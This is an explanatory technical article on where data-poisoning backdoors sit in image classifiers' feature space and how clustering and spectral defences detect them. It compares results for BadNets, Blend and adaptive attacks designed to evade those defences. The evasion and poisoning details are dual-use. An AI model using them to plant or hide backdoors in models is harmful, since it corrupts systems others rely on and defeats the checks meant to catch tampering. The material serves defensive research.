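# Where backdoors sit in a neural network's feature space, and what that means for defence

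## What is a backdoor, and what does it mean to locate one in feature space?

A backdoor, also called a trojan, is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a neural network during training. The network handles ordinary inputs normally, but when an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, it gives the answer the attacker chose. Much of the field goes back to *BadNets*, by Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), who trained a detector of American traffic signs on doctored photographs. The detector mistook 90.3% of stop signs with a yellow square on them for speed-limit signs, while its average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a detector trained on unaltered photographs. They then stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office, and the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

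The attack is practical because few people control their whole training process. Most download datasets, rent training from a cloud provider or start from a model that somebody else trained. The usual check before accepting a model is to measure its accuracy on held-out data, but this does not reveal a backdoor because the held-out data contain no triggers. A backdoor differs from an adversarial example, which is a small change to an input that fools an honestly trained network by exploiting an unintended flaw.

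Many defences search for a backdoor in the vectors a network computes between input and output, and they depend on an assumption about where the backdoor sits. To test such an assumption, we need to define "where", because the literature uses the word in several senses.

### The attack and its measures

The running example uses CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes such as airplane, frog and truck, with 50,000 training images. The attacker takes 5,000 of these, stamps a small white square in the corner of each and changes the label to "airplane". Somebody then trains a network on the whole set in the usual way, adjusting the weights to reduce the total error over all 50,000 images. Recognising objects in the ordinary way lowers the error on the 45,000 untouched images. Answering "airplane" whenever the square is there is a much simpler rule that lowers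 the error on the 5,000 altered ones, and one set of weights can do both.

Gu and colleagues picture a backdoored network as two networks side by side, one that recognises objects and one that only detects the trigger, with a last step that lets the detector override the recogniser's output. An attacker who could choose the architecture would build that. Usually the victim fixes the architecture, so training has to fit the detector into the same layers that recognise objects. Locating a backdoor means finding out how those layers implement the detector.

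Here airplane is the target class, the 5,000 altered images are poisoned samples, and a photograph of a frog with the square on it, shown to the finished network, is a triggered input. The poisoning rate, the share of the training set that is poisoned, is 10%. If an attacker instead adds 5,000 patched copies and leaves the originals in, the training set is 9.1% poisoned, but some papers divide by the size of the original set and still write 10%. A rate of 10% is high by current standards, though not by earlier ones. The attacks compared in *SoK* (Abad, Tajalli and colleagues, 2023) had used rates from 0.5% to 50%, while the benchmark suite *BackdoorBench* (2024) covers 0.1% to 10%, or 50 to 5,000 images on CIFAR-10. Much lower rates can also work. In a face-recognition experiment in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017),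 an attack needed only about 50 poisoned samples in a training set of around 600,000 images to succeed more than 90% of the time.

Two numbers describe the outcome. Clean accuracy is the network's accuracy on ordinary test images, and the attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs that it assigns to the target class. With ten equally common classes, the ASR starts from about 10% rather than zero, because even a network without a backdoor labels roughly a tenth of the test images as airplanes, with or without the square. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) tested a setup close to the running example on a ResNet-18, a common mid-sized image network. At a 10% poisoning rate, they measured 97.3% ASR and 78.9% clean accuracy, about a seventh of a percentage point below the 79.0% that the same network reached without poisoning.

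Other groups get more accurate classifiers with the same kind of attack. *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes* (2024) reports 91.3% clean accuracy and 95.0% ASR, again at 10% poisoning. *Prompting the Unseen* (2024) reports 93.6% and 100%, compared with 93.7% clean accuracy for a clean model. ASR is high in all of these networks, and the differences in clean accuracy probably come from how they were trained. The weakest network had at most 20 passes over the data, starting from weights learned on another dataset.

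Two attacks recur throughout the literature. BadNets, which takes its name from the 2017 paper, stamps a small fixed pattern on some training images and relabels them, as in the running example. Blend, which Chen and colleagues introduced, mixes a whole second picture faintly into the image, pixel by pixel, by the formula

α · pattern + (1 − α) · image,

where α sets how visible the pattern is. The pattern can be almost anything; they used a Hello Kitty drawing and a square of random noise. Chen and colleagues also noticed that the attacker need not use the same α throughout. A small value hides the pattern in the training data, and a larger one at the time of attack raises the success rate.

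Both attacks are usually dirty-label. The poisoned frog is labelled "airplane", and a person who looked at the image and label together would see the mismatch. In clean-label poisoning, the labels stay correct. The attacker alters only photographs that really show airplanes, typically distorting the airplane so that the trigger is easier to learn from. This is harder to spot by eye and harder to carry out. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) notes that it tends to need more elaborate optimisation and stronger assumptions about what the attacker knows. Some attacks compute a new trigger for each image. Those generally require control over the training algorithm, so *Variance-Based Defense Against Blended Backdoor Attacks* (2025) treats fixed patterns as the more realistic threat when the attacker is an insider who can change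 only the data.

### From pixels to feature vectors

An image classifier has two parts. The feature extractor, written φ, comprises nearly all the layers and turns an image x into a list of numbers z = φ(x), the feature vector. In a ResNet-18 that list has 512 entries. The classifier head, written g, is a single layer on top. It holds a weight vector w and a constant b for each class k, computes the score

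s_k = w_k · z + b_k

and picks the class with the highest score. (A further function, softmax, turns the scores into probabilities but leaves their order alone.) The whole classifier is f = g ∘ φ, first φ and then g. Feature space is the space in which z lives. One can cut the network at an earlier layer and study the vectors there instead, and the answer to "where is the backdoor?" may change with the cut.

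The decision region of a class is the set of all vectors z for which that class has the highest score. Because the scores are linear in z, the border between any two classes is flat, and each region is bounded by a handful of these flat borders. Apart from ties on the borders, every vector belongs to exactly one class, including vectors that no photograph has ever produced. Most of the airplane region may therefore contain no vectors from airplane photographs.

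The class manifold is much smaller than the airplane region. Researchers assume that feature vectors of real airplane photographs lie close to a surface of far fewer than 512 dimensions, along which pose, background, lighting and so on vary. Nobody has an equation for this surface, so researchers estimate it from samples. A good deal of the later argument depends on how well the manifold assumption holds.

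A two-dimensional example shows why the distinction matters. Suppose the feature vector has only two entries, x and y, and the only classes are frog and airplane. Clean airplanes lie along a short curve around the point (3, 0), and clean frogs lie along another around (−3, 0). The head computes x + 2y and classifies the input as an airplane when the result is positive. Suppose that stamping the square on a frog raises y by 4. The frog moves from (−3, 0) to (−3, 4), and its score becomes −3 + 8 = 5. This puts it inside the airplane decision region, with a higher score than a typical real airplane, which scores 3. But the patched frog is still far from the airplane manifold. It lies about 7 units from the nearest real airplanes and only 4 from where it started.

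A different network, trained on the same data, might respond to the square by raising x by 6. This puts the frog at (3, 0), in the middle of the airplanes. Both networks have the same clean accuracy and ASR, so you can tell them apart only by looking at the feature vectors.

Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, base their theory on a layout close to the first of these two. Their data form three clouds: the clean source class around a point μ, the clean target class around −μ, and the poisoned samples around μ + αv, which is the source class shifted by a distance α in the trigger's direction v. They call the trigger hidden when v is at right angles to μ (after correcting for the shape of the clouds), as the y-axis is to the x-axis above. But this layout is an assumption of a solvable model, and the clouds are made of inputs to a single artificial neuron,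 so finding out how a trained image network's features are arranged still takes measurement.

### The categories in one survey

The survey by Abbasi and colleagues is the most explicit attempt to sort backdoors by their place in the network. Under the heading "representation stage", they say there are five kinds but describe only four.

- Instance-specific backdoors depend on a signal computed for each input, or on a narrow region of feature space that few inputs reach. Their main example is an attack that trains a second network to draw a fresh trigger for every image.
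- Class-wide or manifold-level backdoors move many inputs into the distribution of the target class. They place BadNets and Blend here, on the view that triggered inputs merge with genuine members of the target class, a claim that needs checking against measured features.
- In neuron or parameter hijacking the attacker edits the network itself: a few weights, a small added subnetwork, even single bits in the memory that stores the model.
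- Distributed backdoors spread their effect over many layers. The example is WaNet, which bends the image very slightly instead of adding anything to it.

These categories come from the survey by Abbasi and colleagues, who note that one work may fall under several of them. BadEncoder, for example, is an attack that corrupts a pre-trained feature extractor so that every classifier built on it inherits the backdoor. The survey lists it under both instance-specific attacks and parameter hijacking. A later passage on image classification places it in a third category by citing it for carrying manifold-level associations into new classifiers.

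These categories overlap because they describe different aspects of an attack. "Instance-specific" describes the trigger, "class-wide" describes where the features end up, "hijacking" mostly describes how the attacker got the backdoor in, and "distributed" describes which parts of the network take part. A single attack can have a property of each kind, so the terms are useful for describing attacks, but they aren't rival hypotheses that an experiment could decide between.

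### What "where" can mean

We can ask where the patched frog's feature vector lands, how far and in which direction the patch moved it, and which units' outputs changed. Each question needs its own measurement, and all three have answers for the same backdoor. In the two-dimensional picture, the frog lands at (−3, 4), the patch moved it 4 units straight up, and only the output of the unit that computes y changed.

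In the CIFAR-10 network of Abad and colleagues, 97.3% of triggered inputs land in the airplane decision region. This figure is just the attack success rate described geometrically. It is more informative to know where inside the region they land, but that requires a clear definition of the backdoor region. Abad and colleagues first introduce it as a subset of the target class's decision region, then later define it as the whole of that region. Under the wider definition, the backdoor region also contains every real airplane that the network recognises, so finding a triggered input there shows only that the network classified it as an airplane. The narrower definition is more useful because it covers only the part of the decision region into which triggers actually move inputs, and the location of that part still has to be found.

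Abad and colleagues measured how a trigger displaces images in feature space. They took validation images that the network classified correctly, averaged their feature vectors with and without the trigger, and subtracted one average from the other. The difference, scaled to length 1, is their backdoor direction. To test it, they took 100 images without triggers and moved their feature vectors along this direction without changing the pixels. The mean probability of the target class was about 7% at the start, about 90% at 0.6 of the distance that the real trigger moves an image, and close to 100% at the full distance.

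So moving in that direction is enough to produce the attacker's answer, but the direction may not be specific to the backdoor. With a linear head, any direction in which the airplane score grows faster than every other score eventually leads into the airplane region. In the two-dimensional picture, both (0, 1) and (1, 0) do this, although (1, 0) merely points from the frogs to the real airplanes.

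The average displacement doesn't determine how the triggered inputs are arranged in feature space. CIFAR-10 has nine classes besides airplane, and their clean features start in nine different places. If the patch adds the same vector to every image, the triggered inputs keep their original arrangement and end up as nine separate groups. If they instead end up in one tight clump, then frogs and trucks must have moved by different vectors, and the backdoor direction is the mean of quite different displacements. We also can't tell from the landing place alone whether all the inputs moved by the same vector.

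Each entry of the feature vector is the output of one unit, so the displacement shows how much each unit changed. A unit's contribution to the answer is its change multiplied by the weight the head gives it. In the picture, the head's weights are 1 and 2 and the displacement is (0, 4), so the first unit contributes nothing and the second contributes 8. Suppose another network computes the same two features along axes turned by 45 degrees. The distances, the border, the landing place and the ASR stay the same, but the displacement becomes (2.8, 2.8) and the two units contribute 6 and 2. A backdoor can therefore lie along a single direction but be spread over several neurons, in which case a defender who deletes one of them may remove only part of its effect.

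Gu and colleagues made this kind of comparison in 2017 on the traffic-sign network. They averaged the activations of the last convolutional layer over clean images and over triggered ones, took the difference, and found three groups of neurons that were active only when the trigger was present. The other neurons hardly reacted to it. In a small network for handwritten digits, they had found filters dedicated to the trigger in the first layer, but they found none in the first layer of the traffic-sign network. They suspected that the larger network builds up its detector over several layers because signs, and the stickers on them, appear at many sizes and angles.

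BadNets is also the survey's standard example of a class-wide backdoor. The same network could both have a handful of dedicated neurons and merge triggered inputs with the target class, because these two accounts of the attack describe different things. Finding dedicated neurons doesn't establish whether triggered inputs merge with the target class, so that has to be measured.

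## Do poisoned samples form their own cluster within the target class?

Most measurements indicate that poisoned samples from BadNets and Blend stay separate enough from the target class's clean samples for clustering defences to find them. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, trained networks on CIFAR-10 with 150 poisoned samples. A simple clustering defence found all the BadNets samples, and a stronger defence found 96.4% of the Blend samples. Abbasi and colleagues write in their survey that under these two attacks the feature vectors of poisoned or triggered inputs collapse into the target class's distribution, so that clustering defences struggle to pick them out. But elsewhere in the survey they write that mislabelled poison, which both attacks use, is often the easiest kind for such defences to detect.

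A poisoned sample can land in the target class's decision region without joining the class's clean features, and the claim of collapse seems to rest on confusing the two. In the last section's two-dimensional picture, the patched frog landed in the airplane region but stayed far from the real airplanes. Training penalises the network for failing to label a patched frog "airplane", not for giving it features unlike an airplane's. An ASR of 100% is therefore compatible with poisoned samples forming a group entirely separate from the clean ones.

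Qi and colleagues point out that some other attacks do make poisoned and clean samples indistinguishable in feature space. In those attacks, the attacker controls the whole training process and adds that goal to the training objective. An attacker who can only insert altered images into the training data cannot change the objective.

Latent separability is the assumption that poisoned and clean samples with the target label form distinct groups in feature space. A defender who relies on it has to find the groups without knowing which samples are poisoned, and the search can fail even when the groups are far apart.

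### Looking for the direction of greatest variance

*Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) proposed a defence that looks for poisoned samples along a single direction in feature space. The defender trains a network on the suspect data and then examines the samples one label at a time, such as "airplane".

1. Compute the feature vector z_i of each image and subtract the average z̄ of the whole group.
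2. Find the unit vector v along which the centred vectors vary most. This is the top singular vector of the matrix that holds them, also known as the first principal component.
3. Give each image the score τ_i = ((z_i − z̄) · v)².
4. Remove the images with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the defender thinks an attacker could have planted.

After doing this for every label, the defender trains a new network on the remaining images. Because the defender doesn't know the target class, the other classes lose images too. To allow for 150 poisoned samples on CIFAR-10, the defender removes 225 images from each of the ten classes, or 4.5% of the data.

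A small example shows why the top direction can give the poison away. Suppose 100 images carry the label, of which 90 are clean and 10 poisoned, and that the feature vector has two entries. The clean samples centre on (0, 0), with variance 1 along both axes. The poisoned samples have the same spread but centre on (0, 4). Along any direction, the variance of the whole group is the average variance within the two groups plus

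ε(1 − ε)d²,

where ε is the poisoned share and d is the distance between the two centres along that direction. Here ε(1 − ε) is 0.09. The variance stays at 1 along the first axis and rises to 1 + 0.09 × 16 = 2.44 along the second, so v points straight from the clean samples to the poisoned ones. The overall average sits at 0.4 on that axis. A poisoned sample therefore has an expected score of 1 + 3.6² = 13.96, compared with 1 + 0.4² = 1.16 for a clean one. If the features are normally distributed, the 15 images that the defender removes will include nine or ten of the poisoned ones on average.

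Tran and colleagues prove that the method works whenever

‖μ_clean − μ_poisoned‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε,

where the μs are the centres of the two groups and σ² is an upper bound on the variance of either group in any direction. By "works" they mean that some threshold exists, measured along v from the overall average, such that fewer than ε of the clean samples lie beyond it and fewer than ε of the poisoned ones fall short of it.

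In the example, the condition requires a squared distance of 60, or a distance of about 7.7 units. The method already works at 4 units, where, with the threshold at 2, only 6.3% of clean samples lie above it and 5.5% of poisoned samples lie below it. The condition is therefore sufficient but far from necessary, as expected when a proof has to cover every possible distribution. It still shows how the difficulty scales. If the poisoned share drops from 10% to 1%, the distance that guarantees success grows from 7.7 to 24.5 units.

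This share refers to the target label, not the whole training set. Tran and colleagues added 250 or 500 poisoned images to a class with 5,000 clean ones, which they count as 5% and 10%, although the images made up only about 0.5% and 1% of all the training data. In the running example from the last section, 10% of the whole training set is poisoned, so about half of the images labelled "airplane" would be poisoned. At that level it makes little sense to look for outliers, and the proof covers only shares below one half.

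The experiments used a ResNet on CIFAR-10, with a single pixel, an X or an L as the trigger. In nine of the 16 runs in the main results, the filter removed every poisoned image. The worst run left 57 of the 250 poisoned images, which was too few to reinstall the backdoor. After retraining, the attack success rate was always within one percentage point of the rate at which a clean network makes the same mistake.

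The poison also changed the spread of a class. Adding airplanes labelled as birds raised the largest singular value of the bird features, which measures the spread along v, from 1,194 to 1,613, but raised the second largest only from 1,116 to 1,207. Adding cars labelled as cats raised the largest from 1,017 to 1,884. As in the example, one direction stretches much more than the others. The same calculation on raw pixels didn't detect the poison, so the separation arises in the features that the network learns (the next section discusses why).

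A class made up of distinct subgroups could in principle confuse the filter, because the subgroups might differ more from each other than from the poisoned samples. Tran and colleagues tested this by merging cats and dogs into a class called "pets" and adding poisoned cars to it. The filter removed all the poisoned cars in every run.

Tran and colleagues described the spectral signature as a property of all known backdoor attacks. Within a year, *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) reported an exception, a clean-label attack whose poisoned images show no visible trigger. In a test with 100 poisoned images among 800, the defender already knew the target class and removed 135 images. For most pairs of classes, none of the 135 were poisoned, and in the best case the filter found about half of the poison. The paper's explanation is that the poisoned and clean features of the target class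 barely separate, so this attack comes much closer to the collapse in the survey than BadNets does.

### When the greatest variance lies elsewhere

Spectral Signatures can also miss a group that is clearly separate. For example, the same 90 clean and 10 poisoned samples could have a variance of 2 along the first axis, perhaps because airplanes differ a lot in their backgrounds, with the poison centred at (0, 3), three standard deviations from the clean mean along the second axis. The variance along the second axis is then 1 + 0.09 × 9 = 1.81. Because this is less than 2, the top direction follows the first axis, where poisoned and clean samples look the same. On average, only one or two of the 15 images that the defender removes will be poisoned, so the poisoned share of the data stays at about 10%.

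Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *SPECTRE*, found that this is common in trained networks. They varied the number of poisoned samples in a single-pixel attack on CIFAR-10. With 512 or more, Spectral Signatures removed the backdoor completely, and with about 64 the attack barely worked. Between about 64 and 256, Spectral Signatures failed, and the resulting networks had a higher ASR than those trained with no defence, because it had removed clean images and kept the poisoned ones.

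Their remedy is whitening, which rescales feature space so that the clean samples have variance 1 in every direction. In the example, this divides the first coordinate by √2 and leaves the second unchanged. The variances become 1 and 1.81, so the direction of greatest variance now points towards the poisoned samples, and the 15 removed images include about eight of the ten poisoned ones.

Whitening needs the covariance of the clean samples, but the defender can't tell which samples are clean. Using the covariance of the whole group doesn't help, because it would divide the second coordinate by √1.81 as well. Both variances would then be exactly 1, and no direction would stand out. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022), which deals with models that many parties train jointly, makes this argument for high dimensions. After whitening with the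 ordinary covariance, the top direction may be unrelated to the poison. The paper also constructs a case in which filtering without any whitening can only raise the poisoned share.

Hayase and colleagues instead use a robust estimator, a procedure for computing the mean and covariance that a small fraction of bad samples can't shift very far. It is proven to work when the clean features are normally distributed, but the number of samples it needs grows with the square of the number of dimensions. Their networks had 4,096 features and each CIFAR-10 class had only 5,000 clean images, so they first keep only the k directions of greatest variance. They may discard the poison's direction if k is too small, and the covariance estimate becomes inaccurate if k is too large. In one of their tests, a k of 60 was large enough to make the defence fail completely. They choose k with a separate algorithm.

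They also changed the score. Once the features are white, one could score each sample by its squared projection on the top direction, as Tran and colleagues do, or by its squared length, which gives all directions equal weight. The squared projection misses poison that spreads over several directions, as happens when different poisoned samples carry different pixels. The squared length picks up noise from directions without any poison. SPECTRE uses a compromise taken from *Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection* (2019). If h is the whitened feature vector and Σ the covariance of all the whitened samples, the score is

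τ = hᵀQh / Tr(Q), with Q = exp(α(Σ − I) / (‖Σ‖ − 1)).

I is the identity matrix and ‖Σ‖ is the largest variance in any direction. Setting α = 0 gives the squared length (divided by k), and letting α grow without limit gives the projection on the direction of largest variance. Hayase and colleagues use α = 4, which in the example gives the second axis e⁴ ≈ 55 times the weight of the first. With more axes and several kinds of poison, however, each stretched direction would get a substantial share of the weight.

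The choice of score made a large difference in their tests. With 500 poisoned samples and one trigger pixel, scoring by the top direction left 118 of them in the data, squared length left three, and the compromise left none. With 250 samples split between two trigger pixels, the three scores left 97, 69 and 30, respectively.

### Splitting a class in two

In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) collected the last hidden layer's activations for each label and reduced them to a few dimensions with independent component analysis. They then ran k-means with k = 2, which splits the points into two clusters so that they lie as close as possible to the centre of their own cluster. In tests on handwritten digits, traffic signs and film reviews, the method put poisoned and clean samples into different clusters more than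 99% of the time.

But k-means always returns two clusters, even for a class without any poison, so the defender still has to decide whether the split separates poisoned images from clean ones. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues suggest three tests. The most informative is to retrain the network without the suspect cluster and then use it to classify the images in that cluster. The retrained network will mostly classify real speed-limit signs as speed-limit signs, but it will mostly classify stop signs with a sticker and a "speed limit" label as stop signs.

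A test that needs less computation compares the sizes of the clusters. In the paper's experiments, clean classes split roughly in half, while poisoned classes split into one small cluster and one large one. The test only makes sense if poisoned samples are rare in the class. In the running example, where 10% of the whole training set is poisoned, the samples labelled airplane would split roughly in half even if the algorithm separated the poison perfectly.

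The remaining test is the silhouette score, which measures how well a division into groups fits the data. For one sample, let a be its average distance to the other members of its own group and b its average distance to the members of the other group. Its score is

(b − a) / max(a, b).

The score is close to 1 when the groups are compact and far apart, near 0 when they overlap, and negative for a sample that is closer to the other group than to its own. A high average over a class suggests that the class contains two distinct clusters. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues recommend treating a class as suspicious if its average exceeds a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15.

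K-means has the same weakness as the spectral score, since it also tends to split the data along directions of high variance. Cutting a bell-shaped clean class down the middle removes about 64% of its variance along that axis, while splitting off a poisoned fraction ε at distance d removes ε(1 − ε)d². By this rough calculation, a poisoned group that makes up 10% of the samples with the target label must be about 2.7 standard deviations away before splitting it off removes more variance than halving the clean class. A group of 150 among 5,000 clean samples would have to be about 4.7 standard deviations away.

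In *Demon in the Variant*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019) argued that a defender should examine other classes as well as the suspect one. Their defence, SCAn, treats each feature vector as the sum of an identity, shared by every member of a class, and a variation, such as pose or lighting. They assume that the variation has the same distribution in all classes. For example, a smile changes one person's photograph in much the same way as another's. The defender can therefore apply what they learn about variation from clean classes to a contaminated one.

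SCAn estimates the shape of this variation from a small set of clean data. Then, for each class, it fits a model with a single centre and one with two centres, both using the shared variation. It flags a class if a likelihood-ratio test clearly favours two centres, which is to say if the data would be much less probable with only one. The direction it uses to divide the two groups is

S⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₂),

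where S is the covariance of the variation and μ₁ and μ₂ are the two centres. Multiplying by S⁻¹ discounts directions in which all classes vary a lot, so SCAn gets the benefit of whitening from its clean data. Spectral Signatures, Activation Clustering and SPECTRE need no clean data. The assumption of shared variation seems safest for faces and traffic signs, which Tang and colleagues give as their examples. It is less obvious that frogs and airplanes vary in the same ways.

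Tang and colleagues designed SCAn to counter source-specific backdoors, which work only on inputs from certain classes. When they plotted features from a traffic-sign network with an ordinary backdoor, poisoned images from two source classes partly overlapped but remained apart from the clean target class. This suggests that the patch had moved images from different classes closer together, in a region away from the clean target images. With a source-specific backdoor, the poisoned and clean features mixed in the same kind of plot, and Activation Clustering no longer separated them clearly.

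### Qi and colleagues' comparison

Qi and colleagues tested all four defences against the same attacks. They used CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-20, a small network with 64 features, and each attack had 150 poisoned samples with the target label, or 0.3% of the training set. The attacks included BadNets, Blend, two attacks with input-specific triggers (ISSBA and Dynamic), a clean-label attack, and TaCT, the source-specific attack of Tang and colleagues. They also built two adaptive attacks (designed with knowledge of the defence), one from Blend and one from patch triggers. Both discourage the network from relying on the trigger alone, so that a poisoned sample's features still depend on what the image shows.

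The table gives averages over three runs. The last four columns show the percentage of poisoned samples that each defence removed.

| Attack | ASR without defence (%) | Silhouette score | Spectral Signatures | Activation Clustering | SCAn | SPECTRE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BadNets | 99.9 | 0.47 | 98.0 | 100.0 | 99.1 | 100.0 |
| Blend | 89.0 | 0.26 | 53.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 96.4 |
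| ISSBA | 95.3 | 0.39 | 63.5 | 0.0 | 91.8 | 100.0 |
| Dynamic | 97.5 | 0.44 | 87.8 | 30.6 | 62.9 | 99.8 |
| Clean-label | 93.6 | 0.40 | 94.4 | 33.3 | 66.7 | 100.0 |
| TaCT | 96.5 | 0.29 | 62.9 | 33.1 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Adaptive Blend | 76.5 | 0.11 | 13.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 6.9 |
| Adaptive patch | 97.5 | 0.09 | 10.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

In all six ordinary attacks, the poisoned samples separate from the clean ones, with silhouette scores from 0.26 to 0.47. At 0.26, a typical sample is roughly a third further from the other group than from its own, and at 0.47 it is nearly twice as far. SPECTRE removed between 96.4% and 100% of the poison in these attacks, and the ASR after retraining was at most 7.7%. The adaptive attacks scored 0.11 and 0.09, which means a typical sample is only about 10% further from the other group than from its own. SPECTRE removed 6.9% and 0% of their poison, and the ASR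 after retraining was still 69.0% and 94.8%.

These silhouette scores are not comparable with the Activation Clustering threshold of 0.10 to 0.15. That threshold applies to the clusters that k-means finds, whereas Qi and colleagues computed their scores for the true groups of clean and poisoned samples. If they averaged over all samples in the class, as is usual, the scores also mostly reflect the 5,000 or so clean ones.

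The Blend row is the most relevant to the survey's claim. Blend separates least of the six, and neither Activation Clustering nor SCAn removed any of its poisoned samples. SPECTRE found nearly all of them, so they did form a separate group, though a defender with only the other two tools might well conclude that they had merged with the target class. When Qi and colleagues doubled the number of poisoned samples to 300, Activation Clustering removed 85.3% and SCAn 94.7%. The group was therefore probably hard to detect mostly because it was small.

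Some of the mid-range removal rates are averages of very different runs. In three cases, Activation Clustering removed about a third of the poison on average, which is what you would get if it caught nearly all of it in one of three runs and none in the other two. The share removed is a poor guide to whether the backdoor survives. Spectral Signatures removed about 63% of the poison for both ISSBA and TaCT, but after retraining the ASR was 1.1% for ISSBA and 96.4% for TaCT.

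All these figures slightly overstate how well the defences work. Training with or without random flips and crops of the images can change the result a lot, and Qi and colleagues reported the better result for each defence, although a real defender wouldn't know which option to choose.

The adaptive attacks lost much of their stealth with 1,000 poisoned samples, because so many repetitions of the trigger leave a strong signal in the features despite the attacks' design. Using fewer samples doesn't hide an ordinary attack, though. SPECTRE still removed 84% of the poison from a Blend attack with only 50 poisoned samples. How well the adaptive attacks hid also depended on the network. In a VGG-16, an older and wider architecture, Spectral Signatures removed 59.3% and 53.3% of their poison, while SPECTRE removed none.

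SPECTRE also did badly on GTSRB, a 43-class dataset of German traffic signs, where it removed none of the poisoned samples from the Blend, Dynamic and TaCT attacks. On the same dataset, Spectral Signatures removed more than 96% of the Dynamic and TaCT samples, but it also removed 17.8% of the clean data. SPECTRE removed samples only from the class it ranked most suspicious in this comparison, so it may have picked the wrong class. Its failure on GTSRB is weak evidence about how far apart the poisoned and clean samples were.

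These experiments date from 2022 and used small image classifiers. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) retested Spectral Signatures on models that process program code. Every attack it tested reached an ASR of 100%, even at a poisoning rate of 1%, and the defence's usual settings were not the best. This fits the worked example, where the defence's success depends on which directions the defender inspects and how many samples they remove.

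Newer defences also use the method. *SCRUB-FL* (2026), a defence for federated learning, scores each sample by its projection on the top singular vector and flags samples that score well above the mean. As written, its formula does not square the projection. The sign of a singular vector is arbitrary, so poisoned samples could just as easily score far below the mean, where this rule would miss them.

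### What a plot can show

Much of the case for latent separability rests on plots. Qi and colleagues open with t-SNE plots in which poisoned samples sit apart from clean ones under the six ordinary attacks but mix with them under the adaptive attacks. T-SNE arranges points on a page so that close neighbours in feature space tend to stay close. It doesn't preserve larger distances, and the plot can change with the settings and the random starting point. Two separate clusters therefore suggest that poisoned samples have mostly poisoned neighbours, but the gap between the clusters doesn't measure how far apart they are in feature space. The plots also colour the samples using labels that a defender wouldn't have, which mark each one as poisoned or clean.

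A plot in which poisoned and clean samples mix is even weaker evidence, because two dimensions can hide a separation that exists in the other 62. Hayase and colleagues show this with 250 poisoned samples and two trigger pixels. The poison is indistinguishable from the clean samples when plotted along the two directions of greatest variance, but stands apart along the two directions that best separate the groups. This probably also explains the mixed features that Tang and colleagues saw under their source-specific attack. Qi and colleagues found that SCAn and SPECTRE both removed all the poison from that attack, and they saw a gap in their own plot of it, although they had trained a different network on different images.

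A better check is to train a linear classifier to separate poisoned from clean samples, using labels that mark which are which. Qi and colleagues did this with a support vector machine and plotted each sample's distance from the boundary. Under their adaptive attacks, the two groups were much closer together than under ordinary ones, but their distributions still differed. Qi and colleagues leave open whether an attacker who can only poison the data could remove the separation completely.

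Part of that remaining difference may come from the fitting. With 64 features, the averages of 150 randomly chosen samples and 5,000 others would be about two-thirds of a standard deviation apart along the best dividing direction, even if both groups came from the same distribution. Testing the boundary on poisoned samples not used to fit it would show how much of the gap is real.

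## Why does training separate poisoned from clean samples, and when does it not?

In the poisoned training data, a photograph of a frog with a white square on it and a photograph of an airplane share the label "airplane" but have little else in common. Tan and Shokri (2019), in *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning*, give this as the reason the two images' features normally differ. The units of a hidden layer respond to high-level properties of an image, so the patched frog should activate units for frogs and for the square, while a clean airplane activates neither. Ordinary training does nothing to make the two sets of features more similar.

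Xia, Niu and colleagues (2021), in *Enhancing Backdoor Attacks with Multi-Level MMD Regularization*, measured how far apart ordinary training leaves poisoned and clean samples. They trained four architectures on two image datasets with four attacks, including versions of BadNets and Blend. At three depths in each network, they used three measures of the distance between sets of vectors to compare triggered inputs with clean inputs that the network assigned to the target class. In about 70% of the 96 combinations of attack, network, dataset and depth, the triggered inputs were farther from the target class than the nearest other class was, by all three measures.

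The gap was smaller at the last of the three depths on CIFAR-10. In four of the 16 networks trained on that dataset, the triggered inputs were closer to the target class than any other class was. Three of the four were PreActResNet-18 networks, and Activation Clustering still had an average F1 score of 0.98 at that depth in this architecture in one test. (F1 combines the share of triggered inputs a detector finds with the share of its detections that are correct, and 1 is perfect.) So the triggered inputs had moved close to the target class without mixing with it.

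Tan and Shokri's reason predicts that the features will differ, but it doesn't predict by how much, or what happens to the frog's own features once the square is added. Two other explanations address these questions.

### Outweighing the true features or bypassing them

The first explanation is that the trigger dominates the sample's other features. A patched frog still has frog features, which lower its airplane score, so the trigger has to raise that score by more than the frog features lower it. In the two-dimensional picture from the first section, the frog's own features contribute −3 and the square contributes 8. This large contribution moves the patched frog far from all the clean samples. Guo, Demontis and colleagues (2024), in *LFPD*, apply this idea to the source-specific attack TaCT. They say its trigger dominates the features less, which makes the poison harder to distinguish.

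Dominance also explains why the displacement can be longer than necessary. The usual training loss keeps falling as the score for the training label pulls further ahead of the others, so training keeps strengthening the trigger's effect even after the network predicts that label. This fits the network that Abad and colleagues studied, where a displacement well short of the trigger's full one was usually enough to produce the attacker's label.

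The second explanation is that the network learns a shortcut, "square means airplane", that doesn't use the rest of the image. The units that recognise airplanes respond to wings and sky, which the patched frog lacks, so the network needs separate units or directions for this rule.

Both explanations predict that poisoned samples will form a distinct cluster, so finding one doesn't favour either explanation. If the trigger only outweighs the true features, those features are still in the vector, so patched frogs and patched trucks should remain distinguishable. An image that the network confidently recognises as a frog should also need a stronger trigger than a blurry one. If the network bypasses the true features completely, all patched images should get much the same vector, and the trigger should work equally well on all of them. The network should also learn such a simple rule quickly.

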